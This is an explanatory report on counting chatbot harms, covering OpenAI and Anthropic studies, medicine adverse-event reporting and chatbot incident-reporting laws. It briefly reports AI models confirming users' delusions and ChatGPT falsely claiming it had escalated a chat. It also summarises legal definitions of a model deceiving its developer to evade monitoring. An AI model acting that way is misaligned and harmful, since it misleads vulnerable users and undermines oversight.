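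The automated test probably exaggerates the progress on psychosis and reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built its tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Those models were therefore bound to do badly, and a new model that was no better overall but failed on different questions would still appear to have improved. A language model graded the replies against OpenAI's own policies.

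The clinicians found the smallest improvement on every subject. They are probably the better judges, although when two of them rated the same reply as desirable or undesirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Two people guessing at random could agree about half the time. A score of 92% therefore measures compliance with OpenAI's policy, and a psychiatrist might still object to some of the replies that complied. But every method showed an improvement, so the October model was very likely better than the ones before it.

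None of these figures measures harm to users, because most harm happens outside the conversation. Someone who stops writing may have recovered, gone to hospital, died or switched to another chatbot. The company finds out only if the user comes back and describes what happened, or if somebody else reports it.

### Anthropic's study of Claude

Anthropic's researchers tried to find users who did come back. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads people to hold false beliefs, make judgments that do not reflect their values, or act against those values. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

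A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated warning signs in the user, including dependence and vulnerability. Finally, it summarized groups of similar conversations so the researchers could look for patterns without reading users' chats.

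Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for Claude to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" to endorse a user's belief that they were divine or the target of an organised conspiracy. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

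The rate varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of Claude's use, which lowers the average. A companion chatbot that behaved exactly like Claude would have a much higher overall rate, because hardly anyone uses companion chatbots to write code.

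To look for actual effects, the researchers searched for users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as acting on it, or who regretted something they had done on Claude's advice. They found signs of a false belief in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 700) and a regretted action in 0.018% (about 270). These are minimum figures, since few people return to a chatbot to report the consequences. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them, often to a partner or relative, and then felt that it was not really theirs. Most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret and still held them.

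The measurements are fairly rough. Opus came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but this standard is lenient, since a program that always answered "mild" would meet it on any set in which fewer than 5% of conversations were severe. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations that mattered. The 0.076% figure for severe reality distortion includes made-up information as well as support for delusions, so it is not the rate at which Claude encouraged psychosis. Its closeness to OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence, because OpenAI counted users with symptoms and Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot might mislead someone.

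The study also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This held even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they regretted an action. Someone whose delusion Claude has just confirmed is likely to be pleased with the answer and not complain, so a scan can find such conversations when a feedback button would miss them.

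Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year and rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released two new models. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the models, because users may also have begun to confide more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Who chooses the definitions

Raicu notes that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. OpenAI wrote the definitions, trained the model to follow them, built the tests and decided which results to release. The company replies that outside clinicians reviewed its definitions, and it did publish the embarrassing score of 27%. But it summarised its taxonomies in only a few sentences. If it later counted only "clear" signs of psychosis instead of "possible"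 ones, the reported number of affected users would fall even if no one had got better, and outsiders might not be able to tell that the definition had changed.

Anthropic has published the instructions it gave its classifiers, so other companies can use them to produce more comparable figures. If OpenAI and Google did, all three companies would be counting the same thing, though differences between their users would still affect the results. An independent auditor could do more by choosing the sample, having clinicians read some of the unflagged conversations, and publishing the classifiers' precision and recall. The auditor would need access to private conversations, which many users would reasonably dislike.

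### The cost in privacy

Some people were alarmed that OpenAI could produce its figures at all. Bauschard argued in *OpenAI Just Told Us How Much They Know About All of US* that the figures show how much OpenAI can learn about its users' most vulnerable moments.

A company can count crises by removing names from a sample of conversations and publishing only the totals, but it has to identify a user to alert their friend or parent. False alarms make the intrusion on privacy worse. With the hypothetical classifier, 99 of every 100 flagged messages that a reviewer opened would come from people who were not having a crisis, and some of those messages would be very private.

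Staff and contractors already read conversations for reasons other than finding harm. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Someone who works with the ChatGPT conversations did not think users would imagine a contractor analysing their chats.

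The companies mainly answer that they limit what they pass on. OpenAI tells a trusted contact only that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, and does not send the conversation. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that parents cannot read a teenager's chats by default and that, in an emergency, the company shares only what someone needs to protect the child. These limits protect users' privacy from their relatives but do not restrict what OpenAI can read.

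Stronger privacy also makes a scan less informative. Anthropic's privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they could not follow a user whose delusion grew over several weeks. The safety notes that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 can connect warning signs from separate chats, but only because the company keeps a temporary record of what may be a user's worst moments. Some people who know this will say less to the chatbot or switch to one whose maker does not scan conversations.

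Asking for consent would avoid part of this conflict. A company could ask a random sample of adults to let researchers follow their conversations for six months and to answer regular questions about their health, as Limbic's trial participants did. The people who agreed would not be typical, and someone in the middle of a delusion might well refuse. But the researchers could compare what the chatbot wrote with what happened to the user afterwards, which a scan of conversations cannot do.

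## How does adverse event reporting for medicines work?

A drug company learns of many harms only because a patient, relative or doctor reports them. The law therefore requires the company to record, investigate and pass on these reports, even if it doubts that the drug caused the harm. This system works well for rare, unusual injuries, but much less well when a drug increases something that was already common, such as suicidal thoughts in people with depression.

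### From the patient to the company

In an invented case, a 52-year-old woman starts taking a new blood-pressure drug. Five weeks later her skin turns yellow, and she spends four nights in hospital with an inflamed liver. Her daughter phones the drug's maker to complain.

The company has a reportable case once it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event. The *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), the European Medicines Agency's edition of an international standard, sets out these four criteria. It took effect in the EU in March 2026. The criteria are easy to meet because "identifiable" means only that a real person exists, so the mother's age or sex is enough, and the daughter can ask to remain anonymous. A social-media username is not enough by itself. A claim that "twenty patients" fell ill is also not enough until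 the company can connect the illness to a particular person. If any of the four is missing, the company must try to find it.

Under the standard, an unprompted report of an event counts as a suspicion that the drug caused it, even if the caller offers no opinion about the cause. In *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026), EMA asks the public to report side effects even if the leaflet already lists them.

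The reporting period starts on the day that anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has the four pieces of information. If a sales representative takes a month to pass on the daughter's message, that month counts toward the deadline.

American drug makers must promptly review adverse event reports from any source, foreign or domestic, and have written procedures for handling them, according to *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Under the international standard, companies should also check their own websites and apps regularly. They don't have to search forums run by others, but an employee who happens to see an adverse event there has to pass it on for review. The same applies to news stories and lawsuits.

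### The 15-day deadline

The company next has to decide whether the event was serious and whether it was unexpected. Both words have technical meanings.

An adverse event is "serious", in much the same sense as in Limbic's trial, if it involves death, an immediate danger of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Doctors can also classify an event as serious if the patient might need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. The American rule and the international standard both give developing drug dependence as an example. A week of severe headaches would usually not count.

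An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not mention it, or mentions only something milder or less specific. Suppose the label for the woman's drug warns of raised liver enzymes, which show up in a blood test and often cause no symptoms. Liver inflammation that puts someone in hospital is more severe, so it is unexpected. Under the international standard, a death from a known side effect is also unexpected unless the label lists death as a possible result of that side effect.

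Her case is serious and unexpected, so in the United States the company must report it to the FDA as soon as possible and within 15 calendar days. EU law applies the 15-day limit to all serious suspected reactions, expected or not, and allows 90 days for non-serious ones that occur in the EU.

The first report often lacks detail, and the company has to investigate further. It would ask the woman's doctors about her test results, her other medicines and whether she recovered after stopping the drug. Under the American rule, it must send any new information within 15 days of receiving it. If the doctors never reply, it must keep a record of its attempts to reach them.

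The company must keep its records of all adverse events, including correspondence, for ten years. If it fails to keep records or make reports, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval. But sending a report is not an admission that the drug did harm, and the company can still deny that it did. Without that protection, a company's lawyers would have a strong reason to discourage reporting.

### Where the reports end up

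The woman's report goes into a database with millions of others. In the United States, for many years, this was the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). It received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011 (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*). In March 2026 the FDA launched its replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which also covers other products, such as vaccines and cosmetics. The new system publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter.

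The European equivalent, EudraVigilance, held more than 31.2 million reports at the time of EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). These concern only about 17.9 million cases, because each follow-up counts as another report, so the number of reports far exceeds the number of patients.

The MHRA runs the UK's Yellow Card scheme. It began in 1964, after thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Doctors originally sent in reports on yellow cards. Patients can now report too, usually online.

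### How analysts look for a pattern

FDA (2024) tells its reviewers to screen new reports weekly for most new types of drug during their first three years on the market. For older drugs, the weekly check covers only events reviewers have reason to watch, and a statistical search covers all reports at least once a year.

One common statistic is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares how large a share of a drug's reports concern a certain event with the share for all other drugs. Suppose that a small database contains these invented numbers:

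| | Reports of liver inflammation | Reports of other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 (a) | 180 (b) | 200 |
| All other drugs | 100 (c) | 9,700 (d) | 9,800 |

The formula is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. Liver inflammation makes up 20 of the 200 reports for drug X, or 10%, and 100 of the 9,800 for other drugs, or about 1.02%. Dividing the first share by the second gives a ratio of about 9.8. By a widely used rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 deserves a closer look if there are at least three reports and a statistical test suggests that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

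The ratio does not mean that drug X makes liver inflammation 9.8 times as likely, because the calculation uses only reports, not the number of people who took the drug. The ratio would be the same whether 2,000 people had taken it or two million, but the 20 reports would represent one patient in 100 in the first case and one in 100,000 in the second.

The ratio can also change when the liver problem has not. If 200 people report headaches from drug X, liver inflammation then makes up only 20 of 400 reports and the ratio drops to 4.9, so the headache reports make the drug look safer.

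Comparisons between real drugs have similar problems. Priessnitz (2026), in *What FAERS Anaphylaxis Data Can and Cannot Tell Biologic Prescribers*, discusses anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in people taking biologic drugs. Anaphylaxis made up a larger share of reports for omalizumab than for any other drug compared. Among the established drugs, its share was smallest for dupilumab. The shares changed when the analysis covered only respiratory uses. Omalizumab's American label has carried a prominent warning about anaphylaxis since 2007, which may make doctors more likely to report it. Priessnitz argues that such figures should not decide which drug a patient gets.

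A high ratio is therefore a reason to read the reports. FDA reviewers write a definition of the illness, discard reports that do not fit it and remove duplicates. They may divide the number of reports by the number of prescriptions to account for how widely the drug is used, but this still misses everyone who did not report. To estimate the risk, they need studies that follow people who took the drug and people who did not. The FDA can run some of these through Sentinel, a network of insurance and medical records. A low ratio does not rule out a problem with a drug, because reviewers may find a signal in some other way.

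### Did the drug cause this illness?

In an individual case, important evidence comes from what happened after the patient stopped taking the drug, a step called dechallenge. If the woman's liver recovered within weeks, the drug is a more likely cause, though some illnesses get better anyway. Giving the drug again is called rechallenge. If the inflammation returned when she restarted the drug, cleared when she stopped and returned when she restarted again, coincidence would be hard to believe. But doctors rarely restart a drug that has put someone in hospital, so this evidence often comes from patients who restarted the drug before anyone suspected it.

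The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which works with the World Health Organization (WHO), publishes the widely used WHO-UMC system. It sorts cases into "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", with two more categories for cases that need more data or that nobody can assess. The woman's case would be rated "probable" if she recovered after stopping the drug and her doctors found no other likely cause. It would be rated only "possible" if another disease could explain it equally well. A "certain" rating requires stronger evidence, including a convincing rechallenge if one is necessary.

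The Naranjo scale, from 1981, replaces this overall judgement with ten questions and a score. The woman might score as follows:

| Question | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports exist? | No | 0 |
| Did the event come after the drug? | Yes | +2 |
| Did she improve after stopping? | Yes | +1 |
| Did it return when she restarted? | Not tried | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | No | +2 |
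| Did it return on a placebo? | Not tried | 0 |
| Did her blood contain a toxic level of the drug? | Not tested | 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | Unknown | 0 |
| Had a similar drug done this to her before? | No | 0 |
| Is there objective evidence of the event? | Yes, blood tests | +1 |

Her total is 6. A score of 9 or more means definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. If she had restarted the drug and fallen ill again, she would have gained 2 points, and her score of 8 would still mean probable. If she drank heavily, she would lose a point on the question about other causes instead of gaining 2, and her score would fall to 3, which means possible.

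Psychiatric harms tend to score low on this scale. Lopez and colleagues, who built software to help with Naranjo assessments, instructed it to treat psychiatric disorders as symptoms a patient describes, not as objective signs. Someone with the same history as the woman, but with suicidal thoughts instead of liver inflammation, would lose the last point. If that person was taking the drug for depression, the depression would be an obvious alternative cause, and the score would be 2 even though the drug could be just as much to blame.

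The scores also look more exact than they are. According to the FDA, nobody has validated any of the standard methods. Lopez and colleagues compared assessments made with their software to experts' assessments for 1,562 drug-event pairs. The final categories matched 79% of the time, but agreement on whether something else could have caused the event was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.27).

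A few good reports can still be enough to link a drug to an illness if the illness is very rare. The FDA gives the example of efalizumab, a psoriasis drug. Some patients taking it developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a brain infection that is often fatal and that people with psoriasis hardly ever get. The maker withdrew efalizumab in 2009 after a handful of cases. A handful of suicides among people taking an antidepressant could not have shown whether the drug was responsible, because depression itself raises the risk of suicide.

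### Periodic reports and what regulators can do

Some problems become visible only when someone looks at many cases together, so American drug makers must send the FDA a report every quarter for three years after approval and then every year. Each report includes the cases that did not qualify for the 15-day deadline, an analysis of those that did, and the actions the company has taken in response to adverse events, such as changing the label or starting a study. EU regulators use similar reports to reassess a drug's risks and benefits.

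Most possible signals do not lead to action. EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025. The agency's safety committee took up 60 confirmed signals that year. EMA had validated 33 of them, and national regulators had validated the other 27. About 85% of the 60 drew on reports in EudraVigilance, usually alongside other evidence.

The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists potential signals every quarter, before the agency knows whether they are real. Publishing early may frighten some patients into stopping a drug they need, but it lets doctors know what the agency is investigating.

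If the evidence holds up, the mildest remedy is usually a new sentence on the label, which the FDA can order if the company does not add it voluntarily. The strongest label warning is a boxed warning at the top of the prescribing information. The agency can also alert the public, ask the company to write to doctors, or require a new study or trial. For some dangerous drugs, it requires a risk management programme, such as one that allows only trained doctors to prescribe them. The last resort is to suspend sales or take the drug off the market.

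### The antidepressant warning

It is harder to tell whether a drug caused a suspected side effect when the illness it treats can look the same, as with antidepressants and suicidal thoughts. Fluoxetine, sold as Prozac, became available in the United States in 1988. Two years later, the psychiatrist Martin Teicher and colleagues described six adults who had become intensely preoccupied with suicide within weeks of starting it.

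In 1991 two other psychiatrists, Anthony Rothschild and Carol Locke, reported something close to a rechallenge. Three patients who had attempted suicide while taking fluoxetine took it again under observation. All three developed akathisia, a severe restlessness that is a known side effect of the drug, and said the same feeling had driven their earlier attempts. It eased when they stopped fluoxetine or took another medicine to treat it.

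These were good case reports, but depression itself can make people suicidal. The publicity also made any rise in reports hard to interpret. In September 1991 a panel of FDA advisers found no credible evidence that antidepressants caused suicidal behaviour.

Stronger evidence came from trials in children. In May 2003 GlaxoSmithKline gave the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, data on its antidepressant paroxetine from trials that had begun in the 1990s. The trials showed more suicidal behaviour among young people taking the drug than among those taking a placebo, and little sign that it helped their depression. The next month the MHRA told doctors not to use paroxetine for depression in under-18s.

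The MHRA spent more than four years investigating whether GlaxoSmithKline had broken the law by not reporting the risk sooner. In 2008 it decided not to prosecute. It said that the company should have reported the risk earlier, but that the law at the time did not clearly require this, because the trials had tested paroxetine for a use it was not licensed for. The company said that it had acted properly and had told regulators when the data became available.

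The FDA was slow too. One of its own reviewers, Andrew Mosholder, concluded by early 2004 that antidepressants increased suicidal behaviour in children, but his managers did not let him present this finding to an advisory meeting that February. They wanted to check the data first because companies had described suicidal events inconsistently, sometimes using vague labels such as "emotional lability". The FDA had experts at Columbia University reclassify the events without knowing who had taken the drug.

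The result supported Mosholder. Across 24 short trials with more than 4,400 children and teenagers, about 4% of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning on all antidepressants, and in 2007 it extended the warning to adults under 25.

Researchers still disagree about whether the warning saved lives or led to more deaths. Untreated depression is dangerous, so a warning that scares families away from treatment could do more harm than the drug. In 2007, Robert Gibbons and colleagues reported that prescriptions for young people had fallen by about 22% in the United States and the Netherlands after the warnings, and that the American youth suicide rate had risen by 14% between 2003 and 2004. Critics pointed out that American prescriptions had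 fallen mainly in 2005, after the rise in suicides.

Christine Lu and colleagues studied the question again in 2014, using the records of 11 American health plans. Antidepressant use among adolescents fell by 31% after the warning, relative to the earlier trend. An indirect measure of suicide attempts, based on medical billing codes, rose by 22%, but deaths by suicide did not change. Other researchers objected that the codes missed many attempts and included events that were not attempts, and that surveys and hospital data showed no such rise.

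In 2024 a review led by Stephen Soumerai, one of Lu's co-authors, concluded from the better-designed studies that the warning had reduced care for depression and probably increased suicides. Defenders of the warning reply that the trials found a real risk and that families have a right to know about it.

The evidence for the risk is much better than the evidence about the warning's effects. The trials assigned the drug at random, but the FDA issued the warning to everyone at once, so its effects are hard to separate from those of changes in the economy, news coverage and the way doctors diagnosed depression in the same years. The warning seems to have reduced prescribing, including among adults it did not cover. Its effect on deaths remains unclear.

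### What the system misses

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. In studies of particular serious reactions, the median was still 85%. *Gap in Safety Detection* (Pkhakadze, 2026) similarly reports that voluntary systems capture only 5% to 10% of serious reactions in the community.

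The number of reports for a drug can't be reliably converted into a number of cases, because nobody knows what share of that drug's cases is reported. If 6% of cases reach the database, 20 reports would mean about 330 cases. But in the middle half of the studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, between 82% and 98% of cases went unreported, so the same 20 reports could mean anywhere from about 110 to 1,000 cases.

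Doctors often say they don't report adverse drug reactions because they lack time. In *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, an episode of the podcast Drug Safety Matters, the Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann offers another explanation. He thinks doctors care most about the patient in front of them, and a report to a regulator does little for that patient. He would rather improve how doctors record drug reactions in the patient's medical file, where the next doctor can use the information.

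Publicity can inflate the number of reports. Under the international standard, companies should handle reports prompted by a news story or a lawsuit like any other spontaneous report. This is sensible because a person who learns from the news that a drug can damage the liver may have a real injury to report. Analysts can partly allow for publicity because the American form records both when the event happened and when the company received the report. If most of the new reports describe events from years ago, the drug has probably not become more dangerous.

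Duplicates are harder to remove. The woman's daughter might phone the company while her doctor writes to the regulator and a specialist publishes the case in a journal. The three accounts may differ in her age or the date she fell ill, so a computer may not match them. In the example of drug X, if ten of the 20 reports of liver inflammation were duplicates, the true ratio would be about 5.2 instead of 9.8.

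Companies sometimes create duplicate reports while trying to improve existing ones. Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* describes drug makers that downloaded reports from the European database, tidied them and resubmitted them without any new information. EMA prevents some duplication by searching the medical literature itself, so that several makers of the same drug do not each report the same article. This service has created more than 58,000 cases in ten years.

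The deadlines also apply mainly to the companies. A drug maker has 15 days to send the woman's case to the FDA, but the American rule sets no deadline for the agency to decide what it means. The FDA archives each quarterly list of potential signals once it has dealt with everything on it. Lists from 2015, 2016 and 2017 still appear beside the current ones, which suggests that some of those signals have been unresolved for about a decade.

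## What must chatbot companies report by law?

The main American laws on chatbots do not require a company to tell any government agency that an adult user went to hospital with delusions, unless the chatbot is a medical device. State laws on companion chatbots require crisis plans, and California also requires a yearly count of crisis referrals. Laws on the most powerful AI models require incident reports within days, but only for catastrophes and a few other extreme events. The European Union has the closest equivalent to a drug maker's duty to report harms, but it applies only to the developers of the largest models.

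Suppose the sleepless man who believed that his neighbours were watching him is 34, talked to a general-purpose chatbot for weeks, and has just spent 12 days on a psychiatric ward. His sister writes to the company and attaches the conversations. If he had been taking a new drug whose label did not mention psychosis, its American maker would have 15 days to report the case. The chatbot company's reporting duties depend on where he lives and how the law classifies the product.

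| Rule | Who is covered | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | No single event; a yearly count of crisis referrals and a description of protocols | Yearly from 1 July 2027 | State Office of Suicide Prevention | Yes |
| Washington and Oregon companion laws | Operators of companion chatbots | No single event; a yearly account of suicide protocols | Yearly; laws start 1 January 2027 | At least the operator's own website | Yes |
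| New York companion law | Operators of AI companions | No report required | None | None | Nothing to see |
| California "Adam's Law" | Operators of companion chatbots that admit children | A child's death or serious self-harm | As soon as practicable, from 1 July 2027 | A parent | No |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Only combined, anonymous information, from 2027 |
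| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | Only combined, anonymous information, from 2028 |
| FDA device reporting | Makers of medical devices | A death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | Usually 30 days | FDA | Mostly, without patients' names |
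| FTC orders of 2025 | Seven named companies | A one-off demand for information | Set by the order | FTC | Only if the FTC publishes findings |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for listed uses | Death or serious harm to health, among others | 15 days, or 10 for a death; start postponed | National authority | No |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Developers of those models | Death or serious harm to health, among others | 15 days, or 10 for a death, under the code of practice | EU AI Office | No |

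### What California will count

California's main law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025), has applied since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as software that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several conversations.

It is unclear whether the law covers ChatGPT. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news site, thought it did, but an analysis written for the California Legislature contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with apps explicitly marketed as companions, such as Replika. CalMatters' reading fits the final text better, because the text does not mention marketing. It exempts bots that people use *only* for purposes such as customer service or technical help, and many people use ChatGPT for companionship. A company could still dispute this reading in court.

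An operator must have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, it must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that describes its protocols and gives the number of referrals it issued in the previous calendar year. The office will post the data online.

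The man's case would not appear in this report. He had delusions but did not mention suicide, so the chatbot had no reason to refer him to a crisis line. The company could not add his case voluntarily either, because the report may include only the items the law lists.

The number of referrals will also be a poor measure of danger. Two companies might each have a million users, 2,000 of whom express suicidal thoughts during the year. If one company's software detected 90% of them and showed each person the crisis line five times, it would report 9,000 referrals. If the other's detected 20% and showed each person the crisis line once, it would report 400. The more careful company would appear more than 20 times as dangerous. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which may reduce such differences, but it does not name a method or make companies report how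 many users they have.

An earlier draft of the bill would have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, including thoughts the chatbot had prompted, and to have independent auditors check their systems, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Lawmakers removed both requirements before the bill passed. A count of conversations in which the chatbot raised the subject would have been particularly useful, because it would have measured the chatbot's behaviour as well as the user's distress.

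SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the man would have to show that the company broke one of the law's specific rules, and none of them forbids a chatbot from agreeing with a delusion.

### Companion laws in other states

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the lawyer Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. It defines an AI companion more narrowly than California's law does. In the text reproduced by AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), a system counts as an AI companion only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks emotional questions without prompting, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical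 assistance. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot therefore has a better argument for exemption in New York than in California.

Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm among users, refer those users to a crisis service, and regularly remind all users that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Companies do not have to report harms or how often they detect a crisis, so the attorney general would have to learn of a violation from a user, a journalist or an investigation.

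Washington and Oregon passed laws on AI companions in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. According to *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, both states and California require operators to report annually on their protocols for suicidal thoughts. Washington and Oregon require operators to publish the report at least on their own websites. Anyone will be able to read and compare what companies plan to do when a user is in danger, but they won't be able to learn from a protocol whether a particular user got help.

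Washington and Oregon also place stronger limits than SB 243 on manipulative ways of keeping users engaged. Those limits might have changed how the chatbot talked to the man, but they would not have led to a report about him.

Other states have followed. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that 12 states had companion chatbot laws by the middle of 2026, though its list names only 11. These laws commonly require crisis protocols and reminders that the chatbot is not human.

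### Reports about children

California went further for children in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported the law, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

The enacted text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires any operator that lets children use a companion chatbot to have a public channel for other people to report child-safety incidents from 1 July 2027. Most chatbot companies lack such a channel. A teacher or a sister could use it without access to the child's account. But the operator does not have to answer these reports, count them or pass them on to the state.

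The California State Senate press release *A Victory for Children* described an incident reporting mechanism "overseen by the Attorney General". The law's final text has two separate channels. Operators run one, and the attorney general must set up another by 1 January 2028 for consumer complaints. Nothing in the law connects them, so the state may never see a report that a parent sends to the company.

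If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations", the law also requires it to notify a parent if practicable and to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

The quoted phrase is ambiguous, though. If it means that the conversations led to the harm, a company that denies responsibility could say it knows of no such case. If it means that the company learned of the harm from the conversations, a letter from a grieving parent might not count. Drug makers have less room to argue, because their reporting rules treat any unprompted report as a suspicion that the drug caused the harm.

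When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It can do both, but the crisis line alone is enough. Lecher therefore overstates the duty in writing that a company will have to alert parents if its chatbot detects such a threat.

Independent auditors will check whether companies follow the law, starting by 2029 and then every two years. The public will get a high-level summary of each audit, while the full report stays confidential even if the attorney general obtains it. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million, probably including most makers of companion apps, are exempt from audits until 2032.

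Hardly any of this applies to the man because he is 34. The exception is the attorney general's complaint channel, which the law opens to consumers of any age. His sister could use it once it exists, if the chatbot counts as a companion.

### Why a suicide is not a "critical safety incident"

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are much more like drug safety law, because they set a deadline for reporting after a specific event. Both apply to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 calculations to train. These probably include the models behind the newest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but probably not a model that a small companion company trained itself.

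The two laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it can be any of four things:

- **Theft of or tampering with the model.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- **A catastrophe.** A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
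- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deceiving the developer.** A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A user's suicide does not involve stolen model weights, and it does not meet the definition of a catastrophe, which requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which nine people died, including the attacker, would also fall below these thresholds.

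If a faulty update contributed to 60 suicides, those deaths would probably not count either. A lawyer might argue that the update was a single incident, but the deaths would still have to involve the model doing one of three listed things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or assault. Encouraging a suicide is a crime in California, but it is a separate offence from murder and is not on the list.

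Loss of control is the most promising category for a family, because a single death is enough. Neither law defines the phrase. A family could argue that a chatbot is out of control if it encourages suicide despite its developer's training and rules. The developer would reply that the chatbot gave a bad answer, and that the company could change or switch off the service at any time. The developer's reading is more natural, since these laws are about models that people can no longer stop or correct. The man's case is weaker still, because a delusion without a physical injury is unlikely to count as "bodily injury".

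ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had escalated his conversation to OpenAI. The law does not cover this either, because it covers deception only when a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe.

Members of the public can send reports under both laws. The man's sister could write to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office is only required to review developers' reports and may ignore hers. When developers release a new frontier model, SB 53 also requires them to publish a way for people to contact them. This could help someone like the mother in Utah who could not find a phone number for OpenAI, though the law doesn't require anyone to reply.

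New York sets a shorter deadline, giving a developer 72 hours to report an incident once it has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

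Both laws exempt individual reports from public-records requests, which is reasonable for details of a stolen model. Lawmakers wrote these laws to deal with disasters, not psychiatric injuries, and a company can comply fully with both without ever reporting a user's breakdown.

### When the chatbot is a medical device

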